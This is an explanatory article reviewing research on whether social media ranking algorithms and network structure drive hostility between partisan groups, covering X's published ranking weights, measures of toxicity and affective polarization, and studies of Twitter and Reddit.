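# Do social media algorithms and network structure drive hostility between partisan groups?

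## How feeds, networks and partisan hostility are defined and measured

Partisan hostility on social media is the rude, contemptuous or threatening treatment of political opponents by people who use platforms such as X (formerly Twitter), Facebook and Reddit. Researchers usually study how much worse people treat, describe or regard the opposing side (their out-group) than their own (their in-group). The underlying dislike is older than the platforms. *Patterns of partisan toxicity and engagement reveal the common structure* (Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found the United States had the largest growth in such dislike among 12 OECD countries over four decades. In a comparison of 53 countries, though, the US level was only middling.

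Researchers disagree about whether and how social media add to partisan hostility. Some blame feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Others point to the shape of online networks, and still others think that platforms mostly host conflicts that originate in people and politics. Tests of these explanations all depend on a few measurements, some of which are less reliable than they appear.

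### How a platform builds a feed

Edelson and co-authors, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe three steps common to the large platforms they compared. The platform gathers candidate posts, ranks them by a score, and then assembles the feed, adding advertisements and spacing out posts by the same author. The candidates are posts by accounts the user follows, posts those accounts have liked or commented on, and other posts by strangers. On X's "For You" feed, about half the candidates come from sources the user has chosen.

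X publishes its ranking code, which makes it a convenient worked case. X (2026) describes a model that uses a person's past behaviour to predict how likely that person is to take each of more than a dozen actions on a post. Some are welcome to the platform, such as a like, a reply or a repost. Others are complaints: tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

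$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

In August 2026 X released the weights themselves. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release, lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
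| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

In an invented example, a reader has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.075. The same reader has a 4% chance of liking a political jab, a 3% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, so the jab scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.023, or about 0.147. The jab ranks above the photo even though the reader is less likely to like it. The score is the same whether the reply would be friendly or furious. The negative terms lower the scores of posts that offend the reader, but a post insulting people whom the reader also dislikes may lose very little.

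Antipov explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. When the code came out, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, so a small weight on reports would have no effect.

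Ranking formulas also change. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original poster answered counted for as much as 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 a reply counted for as much as five reposts. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user named Mick, reports that the "not interested" weight changed four more times by December, reaching −55.72. In October Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, though International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on feeds uncertain. A study of Twitter's ranking in 2023 therefore examines a different formula from the one X uses now.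 Readers commenting under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also objected that nobody outside the company can confirm that the live feed runs on the published code.

Platforms rank posts by engagement because every post shown produces an immediate signal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that a company may want satisfied users and steady revenue, but neither goal helps it decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement is a proxy for what the company wants, and companies use different measures of it. YouTube uses expected watch time, while Facebook uses a blend of reactions, comments and reshares. Ranking algorithms could also serve other aims. Bridging-based ranking, for example, favours content that people on opposing sides both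 value.

The usual baseline for a ranked feed is a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Algorithmic amplification is how much more of some content the ranked feed shows than such a baseline would. The order matters because people stop scrolling before they have seen every post. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

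Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and it normally includes reposts by followed accounts, so other users still select some of what appears. Switching from "For You" to a chronological feed also changes both the order of the posts and the presence of strangers. Researchers who find a difference between the two feeds therefore cannot tell which change produced it without further work.

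### Networks and what a link means

A social network, in the technical sense, is a set of nodes (here, accounts) and the links between them. A link can represent a follow, repost, reply, quote or mention, and the same accounts can form very different patterns depending on which of these the researcher uses. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to be linked homophily. It can arise because people choose similar company, because they become more alike after they meet, or because a platform suggests similar accounts to them, and a snapshot of the network does not show which of these happened.

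Interactional polarization is narrower. It is the separation of a network into groups whose members mostly endorse one another. Groups can separate this way without disliking each other, as chess players and gardeners might. Falkenberg and colleagues criticize many studies for calling any such clustering "polarization", as though it were the same as dislike.

Researchers mostly use reposts to identify political groups, because passing a post on unchanged usually endorses it and a repost points to only one author. Two people who keep reposting the same politicians are therefore probably on the same side. Replies, quotes and mentions don't imply endorsement, since people use them to agree, ask questions and abuse others. Much of the research therefore uses reposts to sort accounts into sides, then examines the tone of the replies, quotes and mentions between those sides. This sorting leaves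 out people who never repost political content, who may well be less angry.

Reposts also carry a post beyond its author's followers, so its reach depends on how the network and the ranking interact, which is hard to predict. In a simplified simulation, Narayanan lowered the chance that users would see a given post. A 10% cut barely changed the post's total reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold because the chain of reposts ended early. He stresses that the exact numbers do not matter, but small changes to a ranking can have large effects on who eventually sees a post.

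### Measuring feelings

Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing side relative to one's own. Surveys usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) combines the thermometer with questions about social distance, which typically ask how comfortable a person would be with an opponent as a neighbour or an in-law.

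On the 100-point scale, the American gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year on average over the past few decades, so a change of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of widening.

The gap is an imperfect measure of hostility because it can shrink either when people warm to their opponents or when they cool towards their own party, and only the first is what most people mean by reduced hostility. The wording of the question also matters, because people may think of senators when asked about "the Republican Party" and of their neighbours when asked about "Republicans".

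### Measuring hostile language

Researchers can't read millions of messages themselves, so they use classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples labelled by people and then score new text. For most of the past decade, the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find the text rude or disrespectful.

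Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or examined the service and concluded that it was never fit for the central role it came to play. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion, but the people who labelled its training examples could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. The toxicity score does not measure severity, so a message at 0.8 is not twice as bad as one at 0.4. Many researchers pick a cut-off and count everything above it as toxic, often without reporting how they chose it.

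The larger problem is that the service scores words without information about who is speaking, to whom, or in reply to what. Hartmann and colleagues collect the resulting errors. Perspective misses hatred that depends on background knowledge, and it flags reclaimed slurs and arguments against hatred. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Dialect poses a similar risk, because a program trained on labels from people who don't speak the dialect can score its ordinary wording as rude.

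Perspective tends to miss sarcasm and polite contempt, which are common in political talk. "I'm sure they are doing their best with what they have" is contemptuous but contains no rude word. An affectionate message such as "you idiot, I love you" does contain one, and may be wrongly flagged. When other researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best result at any cut-off was an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are uncivil with the share of uncivil messages that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

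Classifier errors affect some comparisons more than others. If the classifier errs equally often on messages to allies and messages to opponents, the true gap in hostility is probably larger than the measured one. Uneven errors are a bigger problem. A classifier may score friendly swearing between allies as hostile and miss icy sarcasm towards opponents, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. It could also give a dispute about race or sexuality a high score whatever its tone, because the messages contain many words for identities. A large gap between average scores is decent evidence that a difference exists, but it is poor evidence about any single message and a weak basis for saying that one country or year is twice as hostile as another.

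Scores are also hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but service will end on December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old data. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text so that researchers can keep studying the instrument. Newer studies increasingly use large language models as classifiers. These can take the surrounding conversation into account if the researcher supplies it, but if the owner of a commercial model updates or withdraws it, researchers may again be unable to rescore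 data with the same model.

### Three outcomes and three routes

"Hostility between partisans" can mean any of three outcomes:

1. *Hostile messages sent to opponents.* A user replies to a senator of the other party and calls her a traitor. Researchers find these messages in replies, mentions and quotes that cross between the sides.
2. *Hostile posts about opponents.* A user tells followers, most of them allies, that the other party hates the country. No opponent need ever see it. This is closer to what Milli and colleagues count in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, where the question is how much "out-group hostile" content a ranking puts in front of readers.
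3. *Feelings towards opponents.* These are what the thermometer records, including among people who read a great deal and post nothing.

The three outcomes can change independently. Someone who blocks every opponent sends them no abuse, but may read abuse about them all day and come to dislike them more. A few thousand furious accounts can fill a politician's replies while average feelings stay the same. Hostile quotes belong to both of the first two outcomes, because they reach their target and are also meant for the poster's followers. Falkenberg and colleagues treat toxic messages between groups as a sign of affective polarization. That is a reasonable inference about the people who write them, but it is harder to extend to the much larger number who don't.

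Platform design could affect these outcomes in three ways. The most familiar is through what people see. A ranking that shows readers more hostile posts may change how they feel or provoke them to reply.

Platform design also affects who interacts with whom. In July 2026 X began to favour replies between people who follow each other (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that without the change the replies had felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Ammon News, 2026, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces the change to the August code, which raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between mutual followers. A change like this could reduce hostile messages between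 strangers without altering anyone's opinion of the other party.

The last route is through rewards. Authors learn from the attention their posts get, and Narayanan cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more of it. A clearer example is YouTube, which ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012. Creators responded with lurid thumbnails until the company switched to watch time. Rewards work slowly and on everyone at once, which makes their effects hard to study. An experiment that reorders the feeds of a few thousand volunteers changes what they see but hardly changes the incentives of the people who write the posts. This is partly why Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for all its users. They may be right, but authors can also adapt to a new ranking in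 ways its designers did not want, as YouTube's creators did with their thumbnails.

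## Are exchanges between opposing groups more hostile?

Hostile messages sent to opponents are the easiest of the three outcomes to observe, because the sender, the target and the words are all public. Nearly every study of Twitter finds that people write more rudely to the other side than to their own. The gap is modest, though, and research on Reddit has found places where it is smaller or reversed.

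### One day on Twitter in nine countries

Falkenberg and colleagues made the widest comparison. They began with all public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and matched them to a list of elected politicians in 26 countries. Nine countries had enough activity for their method to work: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. In those nine, 140,000 users interacted with 1,837 politicians. Using a complete day of tweets avoids a problem with many other datasets, which come from keyword searches and tend to capture arguments about the most heated topics.

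The researchers did not know how anyone voted, so they inferred each user's side from the politicians that the user reposted. For each country, they did the following:

1. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each politician, and filled each cell with the number of times that user had reposted that politician.
2. They compared each cell with the number that chance alone would produce, given how active the user was and how popular the politician was.
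3. They used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the single ordering of users that best accounts for the surpluses and shortfalls. Users who repost similar politicians end up close together.
4. They rescaled the ordering so that the two largest clusters of users sat at −1 and +1. Everyone below 0 counted as one side and everyone above 0 as the other.

The second step uses this formula:

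$$s_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - r_i c_j}{\sqrt{r_i c_j}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of all reposts in which user $i$ reposted politician $j$, $r_i$ is the user's share of all reposts made, and $c_j$ is the politician's share of all reposts received. Suppose a country has 10,000 reposts, of which one user made 100 and one politician received 1,000. If politics played no part, the user would have reposted this politician about 10 times (1% × 10% × 10,000). If the user actually did so 40 times, the pair's score is (0.004 − 0.001)/√0.001, or about 0.095. If the user never did, the score is about −0.032. Without this correction, the busiest users and most famous politicians would dominate the result.

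The procedure defines an "in-group" as a set of people who repost similar politicians, without using party labels. These groups usually match parties, but not always. The researchers label them "left" and "right" afterwards, and the labels sometimes don't fit. In Germany, the main divide was between establishment and populist parties, with supporters of the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left party on the same side because both criticized the government's position on the war in Ukraine. In the United States, people who mostly reposted Liz Cheney, a Republican, were grouped with Democrats.

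To compare tone, Falkenberg and colleagues took original posts, replies and quotes in which a user with a known side mentioned exactly one other such user. They scored the toxicity of most posts with Perspective, and used Detoxify, an open-source classifier, for those in Turkish. They then replaced each score with its quantile, which is the post's rank from 0 (least toxic) to 1 (most toxic). If the median in-group post in a country ranks at 0.4 and the median out-group post at 0.6, the gap is 0.2. Ranks make countries easier to compare, since a score of 0.5 in Polish may not mean the same as 0.5 in English. To see how stable each gap was, they recomputed it on 1,000 random resamples of the posts.

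Out-group mentions were more toxic than in-group mentions in all nine countries. The left's messages to the right were more toxic than its messages to itself in all nine, and the same was true of the right's messages to the left in every country except the UK. Falkenberg and colleagues think the likely cause of the British exception was quarrels between Conservatives and supporters of parties further to the right, though they also note that a single day may be unrepresentative. Neither side was consistently more toxic across countries. Messages from right to left were more toxic than those from left to right in Poland, the reverse was true in the UK, and there was no significant difference in the other seven countries.

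This is fairly strong evidence of a general pattern, partly because only reposts determined a user's side, so a rude message could not by itself move its author to the opposite side. But the study covers only people who engaged with politicians on one day, in mostly Western countries. It is also observational, so it can't show whether separation causes hostility, hostility causes separation, or something else causes both.

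Posts that mentioned an opponent also received fewer likes than posts that mentioned an ally, although the difference in Canada could be due to chance. The most toxic tenth of posts got fewer likes than the rest, and this difference was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. These results seem to clash with a finding by Rathje and colleagues, described in *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025), that people shared posts about the opposing group twice as often as posts about their own. But those were posts by news outlets and members of Congress about the other side, not exchanges with it. Users may reward attacks on opponents who aren't part of the conversation but ignore arguments with them.

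The figures on likes are the weakest part of the study. The researchers recorded them about ten minutes after each tweet appeared, when 66% to 78% of posts, depending on the country, had no likes. Twitter may also have shown toxic or cross-party posts to fewer people, in which case the low counts partly reflect its ranking and moderation.

Few of the out-group messages were part of a conversation. On average, 8.2% of in-group interactions were reciprocal, meaning that each user mentioned the other, compared with 2.2% of out-group interactions. Both figures are probably too low, because a one-day window misses later replies and politicians seldom answer strangers. Neither problem obviously explains why the in-group figure is almost four times the out-group figure. Reciprocal exchanges were so rare that Falkenberg and colleagues could not test whether they were any more polite.

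Between 89% and 96% of these politically engaged people's interactions on Twitter were with accounts that had not engaged with politicians, and both sides mostly reposted those accounts. The two sides mentioned each other but rarely reposted each other, partly because reposts were used to define the sides. That method does not explain why, in all nine countries, mentions between political accounts were more toxic than mentions of apolitical ones. Politics may make people ruder, or ruder people may choose to talk about politics.

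### How large the gap is

A gap in ranks shows that out-group messages tend to be ruder, but not how rude they are. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, report the raw scores. They analysed 2.4 million direct replies to 261,501 political posts on X from May to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The median toxicity scores were:

| Reply written by | To a Democratic post | To a Republican post |
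|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.156 | 0.263 |
| Republicans | 0.237 | 0.164 |

Both parties were ruder to the other side. Yet all four medians are far below the cut-offs of 0.6 or 0.7 that researchers often use, so the typical reply to an opponent was not abusive by that standard. The effect sizes were also modest. A randomly chosen cross-party reply would score higher than a randomly chosen same-party reply about 60% of the time for Republican posts and 58% of the time for Democratic posts.

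Even this gap may be overstated. Singh and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, guess each replier's party from the original post, the reply and the replier's profile. The prompt listed an angry tone towards Democrats as a sign that the replier was a Republican, and vice versa. The model could therefore label a Democrat who insulted a Democratic candidate as a Republican, and a rude same-party reply would be counted as cross-party. The researchers did warn the model about left-wing criticism of Democrats. They also gave each replier the label that most of their replies received, but this does little for people who replied only once.

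Toxicity is also a crude summary of tone. *Affective Polarization and Dynamics of Information Spread in Online Networks* (Lerman, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) used classifiers to detect specific emotions in about 4.2 million American Twitter replies on COVID-19 from early 2020 and about 461,000 on abortion from 2022, the year the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Replies between liberals and conservatives contained more anger, disgust and toxic language, and less joy, than replies within each camp. Love, sadness and optimism did not differ significantly. Fear was more common within camps, perhaps because a shared threat gives people on the same side something to talk about.

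Cross-party replies were also shorter, by an average of 17 characters in the abortion data and 8 in the COVID-19 data. Lerman and colleagues suggest that people write across party lines to express animosity and to troll, rather than to convey information. The differences in length don't establish this, because eight characters is only a word or two, and a short angry reply can still contain an argument.

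Their other main finding is that anger, disgust and toxicity in replies rose with the distance between the two people, whether they were on the same side or opposite sides. They measured distance on a map of each discussion that placed people who reposted one another close together. Some of what looks like partisan hostility may therefore be hostility towards strangers, since most opponents are also strangers. The map can't show whether distance causes hostility, because insulting people may also create distance from them.

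Lyu (2025), in *Cross-cutting interaction, inter-party hostility, and partisan identity*, also found more offensive speech in response to opponents' posts, and traced it disproportionately to strong partisans and people who display their allegiance publicly. Strong partisans, and especially politicians, were also the most likely targets. Some of the out-group messages in the study of nine countries must be complaints to elected officials too, and a voter who is rude to a minister may treat a neighbour who supports that minister differently.

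### What people are talking about

People also discuss different subjects with opponents than with allies. In *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (2025), Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues studied about 1.6 million replies from a random 1% sample of tweets in 2020. They did not limit the sample to politics, so it includes music, prayer and golf. They inferred users' sides from the accounts they followed. Roughly a third of replies crossed party lines, for both Democrats and Republicans.

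Cross-party replies were more toxic, but the gap depended on who was writing. Among users near the political centre, 3.1% of replies to the other side scored above the toxicity cut-off, against 2.7% of replies to their own. The toxic share of both kinds of reply rose further from the centre, then fell at the extremes. The researchers retrieved the tweets in March 2023, so the data exclude anything that users or Twitter had deleted by then, probably including some of the worst abuse.

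Çetinkaya and colleagues then sorted the original tweets into 177 topics. Topics with more cross-party replies also tended to have more toxic replies, with a correlation of 0.76. Differences in topic can therefore distort any simple comparison of in-group and out-group messages. If opponents mainly discuss impeachment with each other and allies mainly discuss songs, cross-party replies will be ruder on average even if people are equally polite to both sides on each subject. Lerman and colleagues' abortion data offer a partial check, because all those replies concern roughly the same issue, and replies to opponents are still more toxic than replies to allies.

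Some topics did not fit the correlation, and these exceptions may be more useful to a platform than the correlation itself. Tweets about race and gender drew toxic replies mostly from the author's own side. Tweets about schools, health insurance, financial aid and the American football draft drew many replies from the other side but relatively little abuse.

The wording of the original tweet mattered too. Cross-party replies had mean toxicity scores between 0.18 and 0.25 when a language model described the tweet as "hateful", "shameful" or something similar, and between 0.04 and 0.08 when it described the tweet as "gentle", "loving" or "friendly". The link between a tweet's tone and that of its replies was almost the same for allies and opponents. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) cites a study with a similar finding,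 that warm replies to the other side tended to draw positive responses.

Democrats changed their tone more than Republicans did when they addressed opponents. The language model often labeled Democrats' replies to each other "empathetic" or "happy" and their replies to Republicans "hostile" or "accusatory". Republicans' replies to the two sides looked more alike, and Republicans often congratulated Democrats on births and marriages. The people who checked these labels agreed with each other only moderately at best, so these details are weak evidence. But the 2024 medians show the same asymmetry. Democrats' median score was 0.107 higher when they wrote to the other side, and Republicans' was 0.073 higher.

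### Reddit complicates the pattern

Reddit is divided into topical communities called subreddits, where readers vote comments up or down and moderators can remove them. De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, studied how supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton replied to each other in 2016 on r/politics, the largest political subreddit. They identified 27,012 Trump supporters and 4,206 Clinton supporters by their participation in subreddits devoted to one candidate, which gave them 716,765 replies to study.

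To decide whether people avoided the other side, the researchers needed to know what indifference would look like. They reshuffled the replies at random while keeping fixed how many each person sent and received. The comparison came out as follows:

| Reply | Observed share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporter to Trump supporter | 40% | 43% |
| Trump supporter to Clinton supporter | 25% | 22.5% |
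| Clinton supporter to Trump supporter | 25% | 22.5% |
| Clinton supporter to Clinton supporter | 10% | 12% |

Half of all replies went to someone in the opposing camp, compared with the 45% expected by chance. People were slightly inclined to seek out opponents, the opposite of what happens in an echo chamber.

The tone of those replies differed only slightly. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Clinton supporters averaged 0.0575 when writing to each other and 0.0110 when writing to Trump supporters. Trump supporters' replies to each other averaged 0.0126, so Clinton supporters were about as negative towards Trump supporters as Trump supporters were among themselves. Sentiment is also a poor measure of hostility, because "this war is a disaster" is negative without insulting anyone. De Francisci Morales and colleagues claim only that the difference is consistent with conflict.

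Some exchanges between the two camps were attempts to persuade. *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019) found that on r/politics and r/news, Clinton supporters were more likely than Trump supporters to use a persuasive style of argument when they addressed the other side.

Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Polar Opposites*, found results that differed more from the Twitter pattern. They analysed 421 million comments that 5.97 million users posted in 918 political subreddits between 2006 and 2019. They grouped subreddits with overlapping users into 16 communities, such as pro-Trump, socialist and libertarian, and defined each user's home as the community where they were most active and best received. For each pair of communities, they measured how often visitors from one were toxic in the other, and tested whether visitors who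 spent more of their time at home were more likely to be toxic when visiting.

A relationship between two communities counted as "inciting" if at least 5.6% of visitors' comments were toxic, and "polarizing" if visitors more devoted to their home community tended to be more toxic. Counting each direction separately, 11 of the 50 relationships between communities on the same side of politics were both inciting and polarizing, compared with 4 of the 60 between communities on opposing sides. Nine of the 11 were on the left.

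This result does not necessarily mean that allies fight more than enemies do, because much of the hostility in partisan communities was about opponents. The researchers read 400 toxic comments that people had left in communities on their own side. Among the comments with a clear target, about 75% of those on the left and 83% of those on the right attacked political opponents, most of whom were not there to read them. The rest were infighting, over candidates or between rival ideologies such as anarchism and state socialism.

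Moderation may also have produced some of the result. Researchers see only the comments that moderators left up, and moderators may delete an outsider's insult faster than a regular's. This makes the largest effect in the data look suspicious. The more time pro-Trump users spent in their home communities, the less toxic they appeared in left-wing ones, and the most devoted appeared almost 70 times less likely to be toxic there. Efstratiou and colleagues suspect that left-wing moderators were removing their comments. Falkenberg and colleagues had far less of this problem because they captured tweets within minutes of posting.

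### Learning rudeness from allies

If much of the hostile talk about opponents takes place among allies, people may also learn toxic behaviour from their allies. Zoizner and Levy (2025), in *How social media users adopt the toxic behaviors of ingroup and outgroup accounts*, tested this with Twitter data from Israel in 2023, a year of intense political conflict. They analysed about a million tweets by 12,481 users and about six million by the 713,231 accounts those users followed. They tracked the users over time and separated toxicity into two kinds: impoliteness (a matter of style) and intolerance (a matter of substance).

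Users whose allies were toxic tended to be more toxic themselves. The association was smaller and less consistent for toxic opponents. Impoliteness among allies was also associated with more intolerance towards political groups, so coarse language on one's own side may lead to more serious hostility.

This weakens the common view that people grow hostile mainly because opponents abuse them. Zoizner and Levy call in-group exposure the main driver of contagion, but their evidence is correlational. Users do not necessarily see posts from the accounts they follow, and they may be reacting to the same news as those accounts. Allies are also more likely than opponents to have heard the same angry version of that news.

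Hostility may be a performance for allies as well as an imitation of others. *Animosity is for the Audience* used the 2012 American National Election Studies, a large survey that recorded the party of each interviewer. In face-to-face interviews, respondents expressed more animosity when the interviewer shared their party and less when the interviewer belonged to the other one. A public reply on Twitter reaches both the opponent and the writer's allies, so a writer who cares more about the allies has little reason to soften it.

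### More mixing or more anger

Two quantities run through all these studies: how often people address the other side, and how often they are hostile when they do. Total hostility depends on both. If $s$ is the share of exchanges that cross between the groups, $h_{out}$ the share of those that are hostile, and $h_{in}$ the share of in-group exchanges that are hostile, then the overall share of hostile exchanges is

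$$H = s \times h_{out} + (1 - s) \times h_{in}$$

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Scenario | Out-group share of exchanges | Hostile out-group exchanges | Hostile in-group exchanges | Total hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 4% | 5.2% |
| More mixing | 40% | 10% | 4% | 6.4% |
| More anger | 20% | 16% | 4% | 6.4% |
| More mixing and more anger | 40% | 16% | 4% | 8.8% |
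| More mixing and less anger | 40% | 7% | 4% | 5.2% |

In the second row, opponents meet twice as often but treat each other the same as before. In the third, they meet no more often but have become angrier. The total rises from 5.2% to 6.4% in both cases, so the total alone doesn't show which change happened. In the last row, people have become kinder to their opponents, but the total is unchanged.

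More mixing raises the total by the change in the out-group share times the gap between the two rates, which is 0.2 × (10% − 4%), or 1.2 percentage points. More anger raises it by the original out-group share times the change in the out-group rate, which is 0.2 × 6%, or another 1.2 points. When both happen, the total rises by 3.6 points rather than 2.4, because angrier people are also meeting more often. There is no correct way to assign the extra 1.2 points to one cause or the other.

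A platform could therefore reduce hostile exchanges just by keeping opponents apart, as X might do by favoring replies between mutual followers. Where allies are as rude to each other as to opponents, more mixing between the groups would not increase the total number of hostile exchanges.

In the 2024 data from X, replies to Democratic posts were more toxic overall than replies to Republican posts, with a median of 0.199 against 0.178, even though Republican posts were slightly more toxic themselves. The gap arose because more of the replies to Democratic posts came from the other party. Republicans wrote 66% of those replies, while Democrats wrote only 29% of the replies to Republican posts. When Democrats did reply to Republicans, their median toxicity was higher than that of Republicans replying to Democrats. Singh and colleagues can't say why Republicans replied to the other party so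 much more often. Republicans may have sought out Democratic posts, or X's ranking may have shown them more of those posts.

Contact between opposing groups and hostility sometimes increase together. In *How Democratic Backsliding Shapes Citizens’ Political Behavior on Social Media*, Zoizner and Levy compared users before and after the Israeli government announced its plan to overhaul the judiciary in 2023. Users had more politically diverse networks after the announcement and posted about politics less often, but their political posts were more toxic. Greater contact with opponents may have made people angrier, or the crisis may have produced both changes. Because people posted less, the number of hostile posts could have fallen even though the share of posts that were hostile rose.

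The formula works well for describing what happened but less well for predicting the effects of a new design, because its rates are averages over the people who already interact with the other side. In *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, a study of 1.85 million comments around a 2024 US presidential debate, Lee and Kim describe commenters who visit the other side mainly to attack it. If such people account for much of today's contact, a platform that drew calmer users into conversations about schools or football could raise the out-group share while lowering the out-group rate. If it instead showed the attackers more posts to attack, both the share and the rate would rise.

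## The view that engagement ranking drives the hostility

Critics of engagement ranking think it gives people more to fight about, even though nobody at the platforms intends it to. They argue that attacks on the other side draw strong reactions, so ranking models trained to predict reactions give those attacks high scores, and more readers see them. Authors, they say, then notice which posts do well and write more like them, which gives the platform more attacks to rank.

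*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes a short version of this view from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked many of the company's documents. She said that a company that optimizes for likes, reshares and comments will "continue prioritizing polarizing, hateful content". On this view, a politician who wants attention and an engineer who wants more comments can together produce this result without either being unusually malicious.

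*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a mathematical model of the loop, in which users' behaviour affects a post's rank and its rank affects what users do next. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation and polarization. This shows that the loop is possible under the model's assumptions, but whether it operates on real platforms depends on whether each step occurs there.

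### Attacks on opponents draw reactions

The best-known evidence for the first link comes from Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They collected 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. In each post they counted the names of famous politicians and members of Congress, along with about ten labels per party, such as "leftist" or "right-wing". Whether a word counted as in-group or out-group depended on who posted it, so "Trump" was an out-group word for MSNBC and an in-group word for Fox News.

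They then estimated how the number of shares or retweets changed with each additional word of a given kind, adjusting for the size of the account's following and for whether the post contained a link or an image:

| One more word of this kind | Average change in shares |
|---|---|
| Out-group | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| In-group | +5% (could be due to chance) |
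| Positive emotion | −5% |

The changes multiply, so if a post with no out-group words would get 100 shares, a similar post with one would get about 167, and one with two would get about 279 (100 × 1.67²). The increase per out-group word ranged from 29% to 57% for news outlets and from 58% to 180% for members of Congress. The names of ordinary members of Congress were associated with 43% more shares and the party labels with 91% more, so mentions of Trump alone do not explain the pattern.

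This method's weakness is that it counts any mention of the out-group, hostile or not. One of the most shared posts in the data, with 82,886 shares, only announced that Trump had been impeached. Rathje and colleagues infer animosity from Facebook's emoji reactions. Each out-group word was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions, but no reliable increase in "love" reactions. That is reasonable evidence of how readers felt, although a reader can be angry about an accurate and politely worded report.

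Between November 2016 and October 2020, tweets in which leading American politicians attacked the other party got a median of 57 likes and 22 retweets, compared with 29 likes and 9 retweets for tweets in which they praised their own. Differences in topic, time of day and number of followers did not explain the gap.

Research on "moral contagion" also supports this view, though it concerns a broader kind of language. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues reported that each moral-emotional word in a political tweet, such as "hate" or "shame", was associated with 20% more retweets. Critics doubted that this kind of analysis could support such a claim. *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (Bownds, 2022) reproduces a passage in which Burton and colleagues describe testing an absurd alternative, "XYZ contagion". They found that the number of X's, Y's and Z's in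 a message also predicted more sharing in four of their six datasets.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages and a meta-analysis of 27 studies. Each moral-emotional word was associated with a 15% increase in sharing in the replication and a 12% increase in the meta-analysis. The association therefore looks real but smaller than the first estimate. However, more data of the same kind can't show that the words cause the sharing, and moral-emotional language is often about something other than political opponents.

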